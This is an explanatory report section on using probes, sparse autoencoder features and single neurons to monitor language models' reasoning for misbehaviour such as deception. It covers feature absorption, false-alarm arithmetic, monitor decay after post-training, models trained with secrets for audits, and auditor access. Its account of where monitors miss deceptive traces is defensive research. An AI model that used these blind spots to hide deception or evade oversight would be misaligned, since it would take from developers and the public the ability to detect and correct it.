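Feature absorption can make even a well-labelled, recurring feature miss cases. It occurs when one concept always implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied it with spelling, where the correct answer is known. The word "short" always starts with S. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", at right angles and both of length one. The activation for "short" contains s + t. An SAE can represent this with a separate feature for each direction, with strengths that sum to 2, or with a single feature along s + t, with strength √2 (about 1.41), which leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well, but the single feature incurs a smaller L1 penalty or, in a Top-K SAE, uses one of the k places instead of two.

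The SAE therefore learns to switch off "starts with S" whenever the word is "short". Chanin and colleagues found this in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where feature 6510 is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" probe as feature 6510's, but it is about five times as strong on this token, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers took out the part of its direction that lies along the probe. This is good evidence that the model still used the first-letter information even though the obvious feature for it was inactive.

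Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested in the study, including hundreds released by other groups, and was more common in wider or sparser SAEs. No SAE feature matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Changing the sparsity didn't fix this, since very sparse SAEs tended to miss cases and less sparse ones tended to raise false alarms. The study probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where a single other feature has clearly replaced the expected one.

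Nobody has run the same test on reasoning features, but reasoning has the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption. For example, checking a sign is always a kind of checking, and lying about a test result is always a kind of deception. A general deception feature might therefore fail to activate on a kind of deception that is common enough to have its own feature. The general feature could still score well overall on a test set that mixes many kinds of deception.

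A linear probe avoids most of this problem because it reads the general direction regardless of which feature contributes it. Chanin and colleagues suggest several ways to fix SAEs, including training them to represent hierarchies explicitly. Making the dictionary larger reduces reconstruction error but tends to increase absorption and disagreement between runs.

### Could single neurons replace the dictionary?

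These problems would matter less if researchers could interpret a model without training a dictionary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire on 15 October 2026, claims that they mostly can. It challenges the usual reason for using SAEs, that single neurons respond to unrelated things.

The neurons here are those in each layer's MLP, not the coordinates of the residual stream. The MLP computes a strength for each neuron, multiplies it by that neuron's fixed direction, and adds the results to the residual stream. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the poles have a single job, although many of these also respond to a few related things. Around 7% combine two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the other 2–4%. Hindustan Times' *AI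 models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar result for the older GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons, but he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He and other researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which would also explain why it responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of Base64 (a way of encoding data as text) and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too.

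Examples like these are persuasive, but a flexible enough explanation can connect almost anything. Cammarata describes one neuron that began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and counts such offshoots as part of a single function. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks this definition is too loose and that several of the examples still respond to more than one concept. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, considers it important but overstated, and notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful, but also allows that Cammarata may have misinterpreted a correct result. The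 audit is preliminary, and a technical companion paper had not been published when these replies appeared.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread and proposes a method for explaining them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. That makes neurons more practical to work with, although a short list of neurons is useful only if a person can interpret them.

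If Cammarata is right, SAEs would lose much of their advantage for reading MLPs. Neurons are part of the model, so everyone studying it would have the same ones, whereas SAE features depend on the random seed and dictionary size. The neurons' contributions also add up to the MLP's output with no reconstruction error. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, would still need another method.

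A neuron that mostly responds to one concept could still be a poor monitor, because a monitor's reliability also depends on how often the neuron is active for other reasons and how often it misses the concept. The concepts that matter for safety may not have their own neurons. Cammarata himself expects "deception" to break down into smaller parts that are hard to predict, and argues that researchers should map the whole network first. Nanda points out that even a harmless-looking neuron, such as one for pointed objects, could contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. A useful next step would be to compare neurons, SAE features and linear probes on the same labelled reasoning, including text with the cue words removed.

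### Rare failures and false alarms

When misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000,000 reasoning traces, 1,000 of which contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 95% of the bad traces and 1% of the good ones. It flags 950 bad traces and 9,990 good ones, so only 8.7% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the million traces were bad, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

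A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. The table assumes the second check also catches 95% of the bad traces it receives.

| Monitoring | Bad traces flagged | Good traces flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 1% false alarms | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| One monitor, 0.1% false alarms | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| First monitor, then an independent check with 1% false alarms | 903 | 100 | 90.0% |
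| First monitor, then a check that repeats half of its false alarms | 903 | 4,995 | 15.3% |

A second probe trained on the same labels and the same layer might perform closer to the last row, because the two probes would often misclassify the same text. A better second check would use different evidence, such as the files an agent changed. It can also be slow, since it examines only about 1% of the traces. But it can't recover the 50 bad traces that the first monitor missed, and in this example it misses another 47 or 48.

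Long chains of thought make a low false-alarm rate harder to achieve. Galichin's model averages 12,400 tokens per trace on AIME. If a monitor flags a trace whenever any token exceeds a threshold, and its mistakes at different tokens are independent, it can make only about one mistake per 1.2 million tokens to keep false alarms to 1% of traces that long. The real requirement is less strict because errors at neighbouring tokens usually occur together. In either case, a monitor's accuracy on single tokens is a poor guide to how many traces it will wrongly flag.

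### After the model changes

Post-training can make these numbers worse without any obvious sign. Few studies train a monitor before post-training and test it unchanged afterwards. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that the features they studied survived on-policy distillation, although the "Wait" feature activated about a third less often on the same text.

A weaker signal could make a monitor miss many more bad traces. Suppose the monitor's scores on good traces follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. To catch 95% of bad traces at this threshold, their scores must average about 3.97 with the same spread. If post-training lowers that average by a third, the monitor catches only about 63% of them. Its AUROC falls only from just under 1 to 0.97, so a developer who checks only how well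 it ranks traces could easily miss the problem. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% again would raise false alarms from 1% to about 16%.

Retraining a probe is simple and takes little compute once someone has labelled reasoning from the new model. Retraining an SAE takes far more compute. If two SAEs trained on the same model can share only 30% of their features, a new SAE may also lack many of the old features even if post-training changed nothing. To find out what post-training changed, researchers need to train several SAEs on each version of the model, or compare the versions directly with a method such as a crosscoder.

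A monitor that developers also use as a training signal may stop being informative.

### Unwritten thoughts have no answer key

The calculations so far assume that someone knows which traces are bad. In normal use, a developer can review the flagged traces and count the correct flags, but this doesn't show how many bad traces the monitor missed. In the example, 50 bad traces remain among roughly 989,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000, on average, to find one.

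Even a careful reviewer can't label thoughts that a model never writes down. Researchers can instead train a model to have a secret they already know, as Anthropic did with the Haiku model in its auditing experiment. They can then check a monitor's results against that secret, but a secret trained in deliberately may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

A plausible label does not show that an SAE feature reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAE features received plausible automatic labels even when the transformer had random weights. Researchers should therefore run the same labelling procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If the labels from that copy are just as convincing, the trained model's labels are weak evidence of what it has learned.

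The best available way to check an interpretation of a model's activations is to look at the model's behaviour, as in the steering experiments on evaluation awareness. But those experiments give stronger evidence that something in the activations affects behaviour than that researchers have described it correctly.

### Cost and access

Running a linear probe on every token takes almost no extra computation. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion to process the token. The encoder of an SAE with 65,536 features needs about 268 million, which adds around 3% for each layer monitored. A monitor using a ReLU SAE can reduce this by computing only the few features it uses, but a Top-K SAE has to compute all of them to determine which are largest.

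Storage is a bigger problem if a developer wants to keep the activations for later investigation. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 12,400-token trace take up about 100 megabytes, so a million such traces would need about 100 terabytes. It is more practical to compute the monitor's scores while the model runs and save only those, along with the text. If someone later builds a better monitor, the developer can run the saved text through the same model to recover the activations. This requires keeping the old weights, because a new version of the model will compute different activations from the same text.

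Anyone can monitor an open-weight model that they run themselves, but users of a closed model usually receive only text, so they can't train a probe on its activations or check one the developer has trained. A developer could give outside auditors access to activations without releasing the weights, or run the auditors' monitor for them. For an independent check, the auditors should also choose some of the test cases and keep them private until the monitor is final. Without such a check, the public has to rely on the developer's own account of how many bad traces its monitor catches and how many good ones it flags.
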